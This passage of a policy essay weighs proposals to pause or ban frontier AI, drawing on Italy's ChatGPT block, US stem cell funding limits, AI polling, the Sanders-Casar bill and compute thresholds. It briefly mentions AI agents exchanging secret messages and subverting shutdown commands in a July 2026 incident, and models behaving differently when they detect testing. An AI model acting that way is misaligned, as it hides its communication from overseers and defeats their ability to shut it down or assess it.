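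That figure covers only software releases, meaning finished versions ready for others to install, and only programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day, 2.4% of these programmers published a release. The block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points, or about one fewer release a day for every 80 programmers. The researchers found no significant change in broader measures of output, or among programmers who listed no organisation.

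A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. They followed more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after. This time they measured whether each person did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, and found no significant overall effect. Programmers in Italy did close fewer issues (bug reports and other tasks), however.

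Less experienced programmers, those who had joined GitHub since 2017, seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the evidence remains strong for better quality but becomes weak for greater quantity. The same analysis showed no similar pattern in the week before Easter 2022, when there was no block, so the holiday is unlikely to explain the result.

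Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Models have since become much better at programming, so a block today could have the opposite effect. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool made for programmers, stayed available in Italy throughout, so the study measures the loss of one product rather than of AI altogether.

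*Beyond Code* (2025), a study of language models in software development, estimates that Italian programmers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. Estimates for the same few days range from no overall effect to a 50% fall, depending on what the researchers measured. Citing the 50% figure as the harm from banning AI means relying on one narrow measure from a paper that its authors have superseded.

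### Getting round the block

Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched for VPNs without the block. On the first working day of the block, actual searches were 52 points above this estimate on Google's index, which runs from 0 to 100. The difference faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a rise of about 9% in the number of Italians using unlisted access points, which are harder for websites to detect, to enter Tor, a network that hides where its users are.

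The researchers had no daily figures for VPN use, and people who search for a VPN don't always use one. Many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers, so the block probably had more effect in offices than at home.

Evasion also leads studies to underestimate how much a block harms the people who lose access. If a fraction *c* of users evade the block and are unaffected, the measured average effect is (1 − *c*) times the effect on those who lose access. For example, if half of Italian programmers had evaded the block, an average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of 17.4% for the rest.

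### Share prices and financial analysts

Investors seem to have taken the block more seriously than the programming data would justify. While it lasted, shares of Italian companies with high exposure to generative AI did about 9% worse than those of Italian companies with little exposure, according to Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. A slightly later version of the paper adds that smaller companies suffered more. The study also used similar companies elsewhere in Europe as a comparison, according to a summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova.

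Four weeks without a chatbot could hardly reduce a company's value by 9%. If a company is worth ten times its annual profit, a month's profit is less than 1% of its value. Investors may have feared that the block would last much longer, or that Italy would regulate AI more harshly than its neighbours. In that case the 9% measures the expected cost of an uncertain future policy, and a government could avoid some of that cost by announcing in advance how long a restriction would last and what would end it. The figure is also a difference between two groups of companies, so it does not show how much the Italian market lost as a whole.

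Bertomeu and colleagues found a more direct effect in a later article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*. Financial analysts in Italy used less AI-generated text during the block, and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

In WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), Bertomeu criticized the regulator for acting "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials" and called for a careful comparison of costs and benefits before any such rule. His studies measure only costs. They do not estimate the value of the privacy rights that OpenAI granted people in Italy and other European countries to get back into Italy.

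### American limits on stem cell funding

The Italian block restricted the use of a finished product. American policy on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body, offers better evidence about restrictions on research. Scientists first isolated these cells in 1998, destroying human embryos in the process. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay only for research on existing cell lines (cultures that laboratories keep growing). Research on new lines remained legal with private or state money.

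*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared human embryonic stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. Both were breakthroughs of 1998 in which Americans had led, but only stem cell research faced a new funding rule. The researchers counted how many later papers by American and foreign scientists cited 16 important early papers on stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. If Americans fell behind in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the funding policy was the likely cause.

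American stem cell research output was 35–40% below its expected level on average. The gap was 51% in 2001 and 59% in 2002 and 2003, but only 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

The recovery came mainly from scientists who had other sources of support. Output at the 25 leading American universities fell by about a third on average and recovered almost completely after 2003. At other American institutions it fell by 46% and had not fully recovered by 2007. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million from donors within two years, and kept the work physically separate from its federally funded laboratories. Several states also promised money, but little of it had arrived when the recovery began. Americans published fewer papers with foreign colleagues in 2001, but the policy had no measurable effect on these papers after that.

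Bush's August decision probably did not cause the fall in 2001, because papers usually take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election had already discouraged scientists. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were also investing more in the field, so part of the American shortfall may reflect faster growth abroad. Since the study measures American output against that of other countries, it does not show how much stem cell research the world lost.

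### DeepSeek, Meta and X

Italy has also blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, for much longer than it blocked ChatGPT. The block was still in force in March 2026, when the Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary attributed it to the company's failure to engage with the GDPR. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted Italian customers enough to meet the Garante's terms within a month. A regulator has little leverage over a company willing to give up the market, although it can keep the service out.

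Ireland's data protection authority has restricted the data that companies may use to train language models. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later, with clearer notices, easier ways to object and new technical safeguards. In August 2024 the regulator went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both companies could still train models on other data.

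### Why a lasting ban on training would be different

Italians could evade the ChatGPT block with a VPN because the service was still running elsewhere, but a VPN would not help them reach a model that nobody had trained. Developers would be the people with a reason to evade a ban on frontier training, and they would need tens of thousands of chips rather than a cheap app. The stem cell case suggests that the best-funded researchers and those with foreign partners would be the most likely to find a way to continue. However, Bush left privately funded research legal, while a ban on training would also apply to privately funded developers.

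A ban on training would also harm users more gradually than a block on a product they already use. When a government blocks such a product, people lose it at once and then look for substitutes. A ban on training would leave existing models in place, so users would lose almost nothing on the first day. The loss would grow each year as they went without the better models that developers would otherwise have built. A study of four working days or a month of share prices cannot measure that later loss.

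Italy's success in winning concessions from OpenAI is also a weak precedent for a conditional pause. The Garante asked for things OpenAI already knew how to do, such as publishing a notice and adding a form, whereas campaigners for a conditional pause want proof that superintelligence would be safe, which no developer knows how to provide. OpenAI could also keep training its models during the block, and losing one medium-sized market probably would not have made it stop.

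Economists also could not easily measure the effects of a training ban after it began. Italy was a useful test because programmers in France and Spain kept their access to ChatGPT. If the United States banned frontier training, every country that uses American models would go without the same future systems, and researchers would have no unaffected group for comparison.

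## Public opinion and the right to decide

Governments would have to decide on a training ban without good measurements of its effects, so they would have to rely heavily on judgement. Many campaigners think the public should make that judgement. In their view, AI companies are making a choice for everyone that nobody authorised them to make.

### The consent argument

The consent argument holds that anyone who exposes other people to a grave risk needs their permission, or permission from an institution entitled to act for them. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery, but a surgeon normally needs the patient's agreement to operate, however good the odds. Advanced AI could kill people who have never used it, or transform their working lives, and they have no way to opt out. AI companies have permission from their investors and customers, but not from these people.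 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

Inventors have rarely needed this kind of permission. Nobody voted on the electric grid or the internet, which also changed the lives of people who had not asked for them. Defenders of the argument can reply that governments regulated those technologies as problems appeared, whereas people might be unable to shut down a superintelligence that went wrong. That reply holds for irreversible harm, but legislators can still act on harms such as job losses after they occur.

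A ban would also affect people without their consent, including patients waiting for a cure that AI might have found. Every policy imposes a risk on somebody who objects, so the most anyone can ask for is a decision made by a procedure that people accept as fair. The consent argument therefore supports a public decision more clearly than it supports a ban. If a legislature studied the danger and voted to let AI development continue, that would satisfy the argument, but only for its own country. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Senator Bernie Sanders's office, but Congress cannot consent on behalf of people in India or Brazil.

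### Whether users have already consented

More than a billion people use AI, and their subscriptions help pay for the next models. On one view, they have thereby consented to the development of those models. That consent would not cover people who don't use chatbots but face the same risks as everyone else. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in February 2026, 51% of American adults did not use chatbots at all and only 24% used them daily.

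People who use AI may still not approve of its development. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports an Ipsos poll in which 63% of American adults said that AI products made them nervous, and the same share expected to use AI tools more in future. Someone who refused to use AI would lose its benefits without slowing its development, so people may use it while wishing that companies would build it more slowly. Nor does using a chatbot for homework or office work mean agreeing to the creation of superintelligence. Heavy use is better evidence that people value the products they have and would resist a recall like the one Sutcliffe proposed.

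### How much voters know

Critics also doubt that the public understands AI well enough to decide. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, partly concedes the point. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), based on a survey of 2,000 American adults, describes the public's knowledge and experience of AI as "broad, but not deep".

Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley University found that familiarity with AI had risen in every age group, and so had negative views of it. Among adults under 30, 47% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier and 27% in 2024. This suggests that ignorance doesn't explain the public's caution, but the two trends may be unrelated, and people can become familiar with chatbots without learning anything about how developers control them. Familiarity may also reduce some worries. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,064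 adults in May 2026, younger people were less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, perhaps because they knew it better.

AI researchers don't agree on an answer that voters could adopt, either. In the AI Impacts survey of 2023, about a third of researchers preferred slower progress and a slightly larger share preferred faster. Researchers know far more about the technology than the public does, but many also make their living from it.

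Experts are the right people to ask how large a risk is, but how much risk to accept, and in return for what, is a question of values. Machine-learning researchers have no more authority on that question than nurses or farmers. Polls are therefore better evidence of what people will tolerate than of how dangerous AI is.

### Power in the hands of the state

To enforce a ban, officials would need to inspect data centres, track chips and punish violators. They might later use those powers for other purposes, or forbid private companies from building superintelligence while building it for the state. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that governments already forbid chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Frontier training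 needs so many chips and so much electricity that inspectors could concentrate on a few sites. The treaties the essay favours would also forbid governments from building superintelligence.

This is a good answer for the first years of a ban, but a weaker one later. The essay accepts that in ten years people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop, if chips and algorithms keep improving. It proposes that governments stop those improvements too, which would mean restricting chip design and some of the research that universities publish. If governments left chips and algorithms alone, they might eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Either approach would require more state power than inspecting a few very large buildings.

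Americans have little faith in the politicians who would make these decisions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 31% approve of how President Trump is dealing with AI. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. Yet about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Many people evidently want the government to act but doubt that it will do a good job.

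Leaving AI to the companies also concentrates power. Common Dreams quotes Jonathan Richard Schwarz, a former Google DeepMind researcher who left because of "the concentration of power these labs represent". In a democracy, voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, while most people have no vote in an AI company. The comparison favors government much less in a country without free elections or independent courts.

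### Polls on the pace of AI

Labow's figures come from the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. On 24–28 September 2026, it interviewed 2,140 American adults from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. The margin of error was 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% called the speed of AI development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The majority included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

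Other pollsters had found similar results earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from 17–23 February. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people through online panels in March.

| Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
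| Blue Rose Research, March | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | None reported |

The share of undecided respondents, in the last column, affects the other columns. If Pew's undecided respondents had split in the same proportions as everyone else, 75% would have answered "too fast". AP-NORC reported no undecided group, but only 64% of its respondents gave that answer, and the other two answers had larger shares than in Pew's poll. Perhaps people without a firm view tend to choose the middle option when they have to pick one. Opinion may also have changed in the seven months between the polls.

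Small changes in wording and timing can also affect poll results. In a poll on 9–11 May, 71% said that AI was advancing too fast. YouGov (2026) reported that when a similar question was asked three weeks later, the figure was 71% among Democrats, 66% among Republicans and 59% among independents. A difference of five or ten points between polls is therefore weak evidence that public opinion has changed.

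People who think AI is moving too fast may still want it. In the Blue Rose survey, 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic, although 57% thought it was moving too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but the poll also found optimism about scientific advances. Its result is closer to the slowdown Amodei called for that month than to a ban.

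The AP-NORC question did not offer "stop" as an answer, so we can't tell which respondents wanted a permanent ban and which would have been content with a few more months of testing. A 2025 Harris poll gave people even less choice. According to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% preferred slow and careful development, even if breakthroughs came later, and 23% preferred fast development, even if companies made mistakes. The poll did not offer the current pace as an option, and the mention of mistakes probably made fast development less appealing.

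### The 68% who backed the Sanders and Casar bill

The most direct evidence of support for a ban comes from a poll that Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, published on 9 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Common Dreams reports that 68% of the more than 1,300 likely voters polled supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

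The headline figure covers both the bill's temporary pause and its permanent ban, so voters had to accept or reject them together. Some of the 68% may have supported only one of the two, and some of the 25% may have liked the pause but objected to the ban.

Voters had also had less than a week to hear about the bill, so many probably formed an opinion as they answered, from the poll's short description. Survey researchers call answers given without a settled view pseudo-opinions, and a few weeks of advertising can change them. Support might grow as people hear more from worried AI researchers, or shrink as they hear about lost investment and competition with China.

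### How the alternatives change the result

A survey by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for public oversight of AI, offers the clearest test of how much the options matter. It asked 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results:

| Choice | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
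| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban in these questions was a conditional pause that would have barred systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was standards. Advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore each cite a true figure that supports their side.

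The institute found the same effect with local data centres. When the alternative to a ban was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep data centres out. That fell to 38% when the alternative included safety requirements and job protections, although the ban was worded identically.

The standards option had an advantage, though, because it described rules that would prevent AI from evading human control. Someone who believes that rules can do this has little reason to want a ban, but campaigners for a ban dispute that they can. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, which is close to the Future of Life Institute's demand for a conditional prohibition. It is hard to know how much of the gap between 82% and 21% comes from asking about AI "smarter than humans" rather than "more powerful than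 today's", and how much comes from the form of the question. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, especially when the pollsters mention no drawbacks or alternatives.

When pollsters do mention a drawback, the majority can disappear. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow countries like China to lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43% and strict rules for 33%, while 23% were not sure. Regulation still led, but by a much smaller margin than 78% to 8%.

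Sponsors choose the questions and decide which results to publish, so it helps to know who paid. The AI Policy Institute favours oversight, and its survey presented oversight as the moderate choice between two extremes, but it published the full wording of its questions so that others could judge them. A sponsor's sympathies don't always produce the highest number. Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, launched a group that commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters in September. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that half of them thought AI was moving too fast, a lower share than in any of the polls in the first table. Voters in both parties also thought the American public should decide the future of AI rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, though few people would choose the billionaires in that comparison.

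Polls disagree about whether younger or older people are more concerned about AI, and the way pollsters find respondents may be part of the reason. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that people choose to join, and found that concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC used a randomly recruited panel and found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Sampling may not fully explain the disagreement, because one poll asked whether people were more excited or concerned, while the other's question included the speed of development.

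### Other countries and slower forms of judgement

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries and 16% in South Korea. These figures measure general attitudes rather than support for any law, but they suggest that public reactions to a treaty halting frontier AI would differ between countries, and that American polls are a poor guide to what people elsewhere would accept.

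One problem with polls is that people answer them quickly and alone. In a citizens' assembly, a group of people, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, hear from experts over several days and then agree on recommendations. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after such discussions to see how opinions change. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants found it acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans and learn from past conversations, provided that companies told users. Meta had chosen how chatbots should behave as the topic, so participants did not decide whether companies should build more powerful ones.

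A deliberative poll on a ban could offer people the choices from the AI Policy Institute's survey after they had heard why some researchers doubt that standards would work and why others think a ban would hand the lead to China. If the 21% grew, that would mean part of the public's preference for standards had depended on not knowing the doubts about them. If the 63% shrank, some of the support for a ban had depended on not knowing the argument about China. The nine residents who studied recombinant DNA for the Cambridge city council in 1976 are an encouraging precedent, but they had to judge one laboratory's safety rules rather than the future of an industry.

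### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

People with firm opinions about AI may not vote on them. Less than two months before the November elections to Congress, voters in the poll for Bores's group ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. Local effects of AI attracted more attention. Ortutay and Sanders describe data centres as prominent in major races. According to Common Dreams, William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for the House in Michigan partly by appealing to fears about data centres. Lawrence also called for a pause on AI development.

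The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the 2026 midterms. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills, which they blamed on data centres. The AI policy publication Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups favouring AI safety did well.

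The elections are therefore weak evidence that the public wants a ban. A voter who chose a Democrat because of a data centre or an electricity bill may not support a ban on superintelligence. The results may still affect legislation, because politicians have learned that they can criticise the AI industry without losing votes for it.

### What a majority can justify

Majorities in both parties say AI development is too fast, in polls by neutral and partisan pollsters alike. A legislator who votes for binding safety rules can reasonably claim public support. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, so the White House's voluntary accord is further from public opinion than a mandatory one would be.

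For a ban, the claim depends on what Congress would otherwise do. If it would pass nothing, the relevant figure is the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation. If it could pass strict standards instead, the relevant figure is 21%. Legislators who control which bills reach a vote can therefore strongly influence which of these majorities prevails.

Public opinion does not determine whether a ban would work or whether superintelligence would be safe. Nor have pollsters asked people in these polls whether they would accept a specific sacrifice, such as a five-year delay to new medicines or a fall in the value of their pensions. The Swiss voters who halted genetically modified crops in 2005 knew that their answer would become law. A person who tells a pollster that AI should slow down has no such responsibility, and might answer differently in a referendum.

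The polls also show how hard it would be to apply the condition of "strong public buy-in" in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. The statement's supporters would need to agree in advance on the question, the countries to poll and the size of the majority required, or each side could wait for a poll that suited it.

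## How a ban would be written into law, and whether courts would uphold it

Unlike a poll question, a criminal law has to define "AI smarter than humans" clearly enough for an engineer to know, before a training run starts, whether the run is legal. After announcing their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar changed its central definition before unveiling the text on 23 September.

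### What the Sanders and Casar bill forbids

The bill would permanently ban any system that met either of two tests. The first, as Sanders and Casar summarized it on 3 September, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The published version of this test is narrower. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A system would meet the second test if it could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do so.

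The bill would separately pause advanced AI systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train, until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

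The bill would also apply to some systems well short of superintelligence. It lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. If the law requires only removal, a company that discovers deception in its model can retrain it, but if the law bans such systems outright, the company may already have broken it.

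People who violated the ban or the pause, or tried to get round them, could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face dissolution, a "corporate death penalty". The federal government rarely dissolves companies, because states charter most of them. But it charters national banks, and since 1992 regulators have been able to revoke those charters for money laundering. The new charters would give the department similar power over AI companies.

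### Whether the definition covers today's models

The wording of 3 September probably covers current models. They match trained people at programming, mathematics, translation and many kinds of written analysis, which is a broad range of tasks in the ordinary sense of the phrase. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, and Axios reported that its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A system that equals people at all kinds of tasks would meet the "match or exceed" test by definition.

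The published wording is harder to apply, because whether a model is illegal depends on which people and tasks officials choose for the comparison. Suppose they test a model on 100 tasks, and it outperforms an average adult on 85, a trained professional on 60 and the world's best specialist on 30. The model is illegal if "human performance" refers to an average adult or a professional, but legal if it refers to the best specialist. Officials could also change the result by adding tasks that models find easy or hard. A legislator could fix the comparison in the statute, but would then have to define the human standard for every field.

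The precursor list may cover more systems than either definition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office supports this reading. It cites the secret messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged during the July incident, then says the ban would cover systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

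The sponsors could reply that they want to stop exactly these systems. But the ability to deceive is much more common than the behaviour in that incident. A chatbot that can bluff at poker or write a swindler's dialogue can deceive humans, and most people would not want to jail its developer. The law would need to distinguish a model that can produce a lie on request from one that deceives its operators for its own ends. Researchers have tests for this, but a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

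A test of whether a system could disempower humanity avoids comparing the system with people, but nobody can safely run it. Officials would have to infer the answer from smaller experiments, such as whether a model can break into computers or copy itself to another machine. The summary of 3 September also mentioned overthrowing or "undermining" the US government, and a prosecutor might apply "undermining" to a system that writes effective propaganda.

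### Critics of the bill and the sponsors' answers

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called the bill "a profound mistake". His statement, *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. The previous December, ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) had proposed monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems instead of a ban. It described current AI as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats", which is harder to defend after July 2026.

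Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too was excited about medical breakthroughs. His reply answers part of the objection, since developers of small specialised models could continue their work, but it does not address Castro's claim about more capable general systems, which the bill would delay or forbid.

Some people also declined to support the sponsors despite sharing their fears. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, credited them with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a federal AI agency and can imagine a temporary pause lasting several years, but he opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral (Marcus, 2026, *The new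 Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). He was responding to the announcement, before the sponsors narrowed the definition.

Sanders accepts that the United States cannot solve the problem alone. He compares an agreement with China to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Reagan's treaty bound both countries, but the American ban would apply even if China agreed to nothing. Marcus's objection to a unilateral ban therefore still applies, although Congress could address it by suspending the ban if talks failed.

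In *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, object to the bill as comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computation. Casar answered those who prefer voluntary commitments by saying that relying on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". He is right that makers of drugs and aircraft need approval before they sell, but they do not usually face a permanent ban on a whole class of better products.

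Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Democratic one, where it would compete with the narrower FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals. President Trump could veto any bill that passed.

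### A moratorium on data centres instead

Six months earlier, in March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a bill to slow AI by halting the building and upgrading of AI data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would cover any site whose owner used it to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover any site, whatever its purpose, that could draw more than 20 megawatts and had either liquid cooling or equipment to supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Under that second definition, inspectors would not have to find out what the chips are computing, but the ban could include a large supercomputer for weather forecasting.

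The halt would continue until Congress passed laws that met several conditions. The government would have to review AI products before release to ensure that they were "safe and effective", a phrase also used in regulating medicines. Workers would have to share in the economic gains. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and nearby communities would be able to reject them. One of the laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly, so construction would stay frozen indefinitely if Congress could not agree.

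The bill would also forbid exports of chips and other computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws, so the rule would apply to close allies as well as China. This would make it harder for companies to escape the moratorium by building abroad, but would also give foreign chipmakers a reason to replace American suppliers.

According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the bill would slow AI down to give democracy a chance to catch up. One objection is that a freeze on data centre construction is a poor substitute for democratic oversight, because it doesn't restrict what AI developers may build or sell. Companies could keep training stronger models in their existing data centres by using better algorithms. The freeze would also protect firms that already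 have data centres from new competitors. Most of the conditions for lifting it concern jobs, utility bills and pollution, so Congress could end it before anyone has learned to control advanced AI.

More than 100 local communities had already imposed their own construction freezes by March. A freeze is easier to inspect than a limit on training, and it would reduce the overhang. Its sponsors can argue that it would give the industry a strong reason to help Congress pass proper rules, because companies could not expand until Congress did. But it would also give companies a reason to push for weak laws quickly.

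### Ability or computing power

Legislators who want to regulate the models themselves can define them by what they can do or by how much computation was used to train them. The Sanders and Casar bill uses ability for its ban and computing power for its pause. Ability measures danger more directly, but a developer can calculate only training compute in advance.

For a standard language model, training compute is about

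*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. For each token the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

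A law with a limit of 10^26 would cover this model. How soon such a limit becomes outdated depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the computation needed for the same ability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it is

*C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months, a developer could reproduce the model's ability two years later with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, far below the limit.

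Eight months comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, several of them at the research group Epoch AI, which used language models from 2012 to 2023. Their range of plausible values ran from 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which is a halving time of six months. These estimates would affect the bill's limit of 10^25 as follows:

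| Halving time | Operations needed after two years | Same ability falls below 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 4.3 × 10^24 | 18 months |
| 6 months | 7.5 × 10^24 | 22 months |
| 8 months | 1.5 × 10^25 | 29 months |
| 14 months | 3.7 × 10^25 | 50 months |

There may be no single halving time. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the past gains came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. If that continues, someone with a small budget will catch up more slowly than the table implies. AI's growing role in research could have the opposite effect. None of these estimates uses data from 2026.

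A model's design can also keep it below a threshold. Many developers now build models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. A model with 1 trillion parameters that used 50 billion at a time would need 6 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 20 trillion tokens, so the bill's pause would not apply to it. It would probably be weaker than a model that used all 1 trillion, but stronger than an ordinary model with 50 billion. A company can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, without adding to its training total.

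A limit of 10^25 operations is low by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, so the pause would stop companies from training systems considerably weaker than the ones they already sell. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure, but only to decide which models need extra safety checks. A low limit gives regulators a margin of safety if better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a capable model, but it would also halt many projects that pose little danger.

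Legislators could lower the limit every year to keep up. If it started at 10^25 operations and halved every eight months, it would be about 5.5 × 10^22 after five years. A run of that size takes roughly 38,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and would cost about $76,000 at $2 an hour. By then the rule would apply to ordinary university departments as well as the few rich companies it covered at first.

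Under a workable law, officials would probably decide which developers to inspect by how much computing power they use for training, and use tests of a system's abilities to decide what happens next. The law could make it an offence to train above a set limit on computing power without approval, or to keep a system after it had failed a test. Developers could obey both rules without predicting the result of a training run, which nobody can do reliably.

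### The powers of Congress and of a new department

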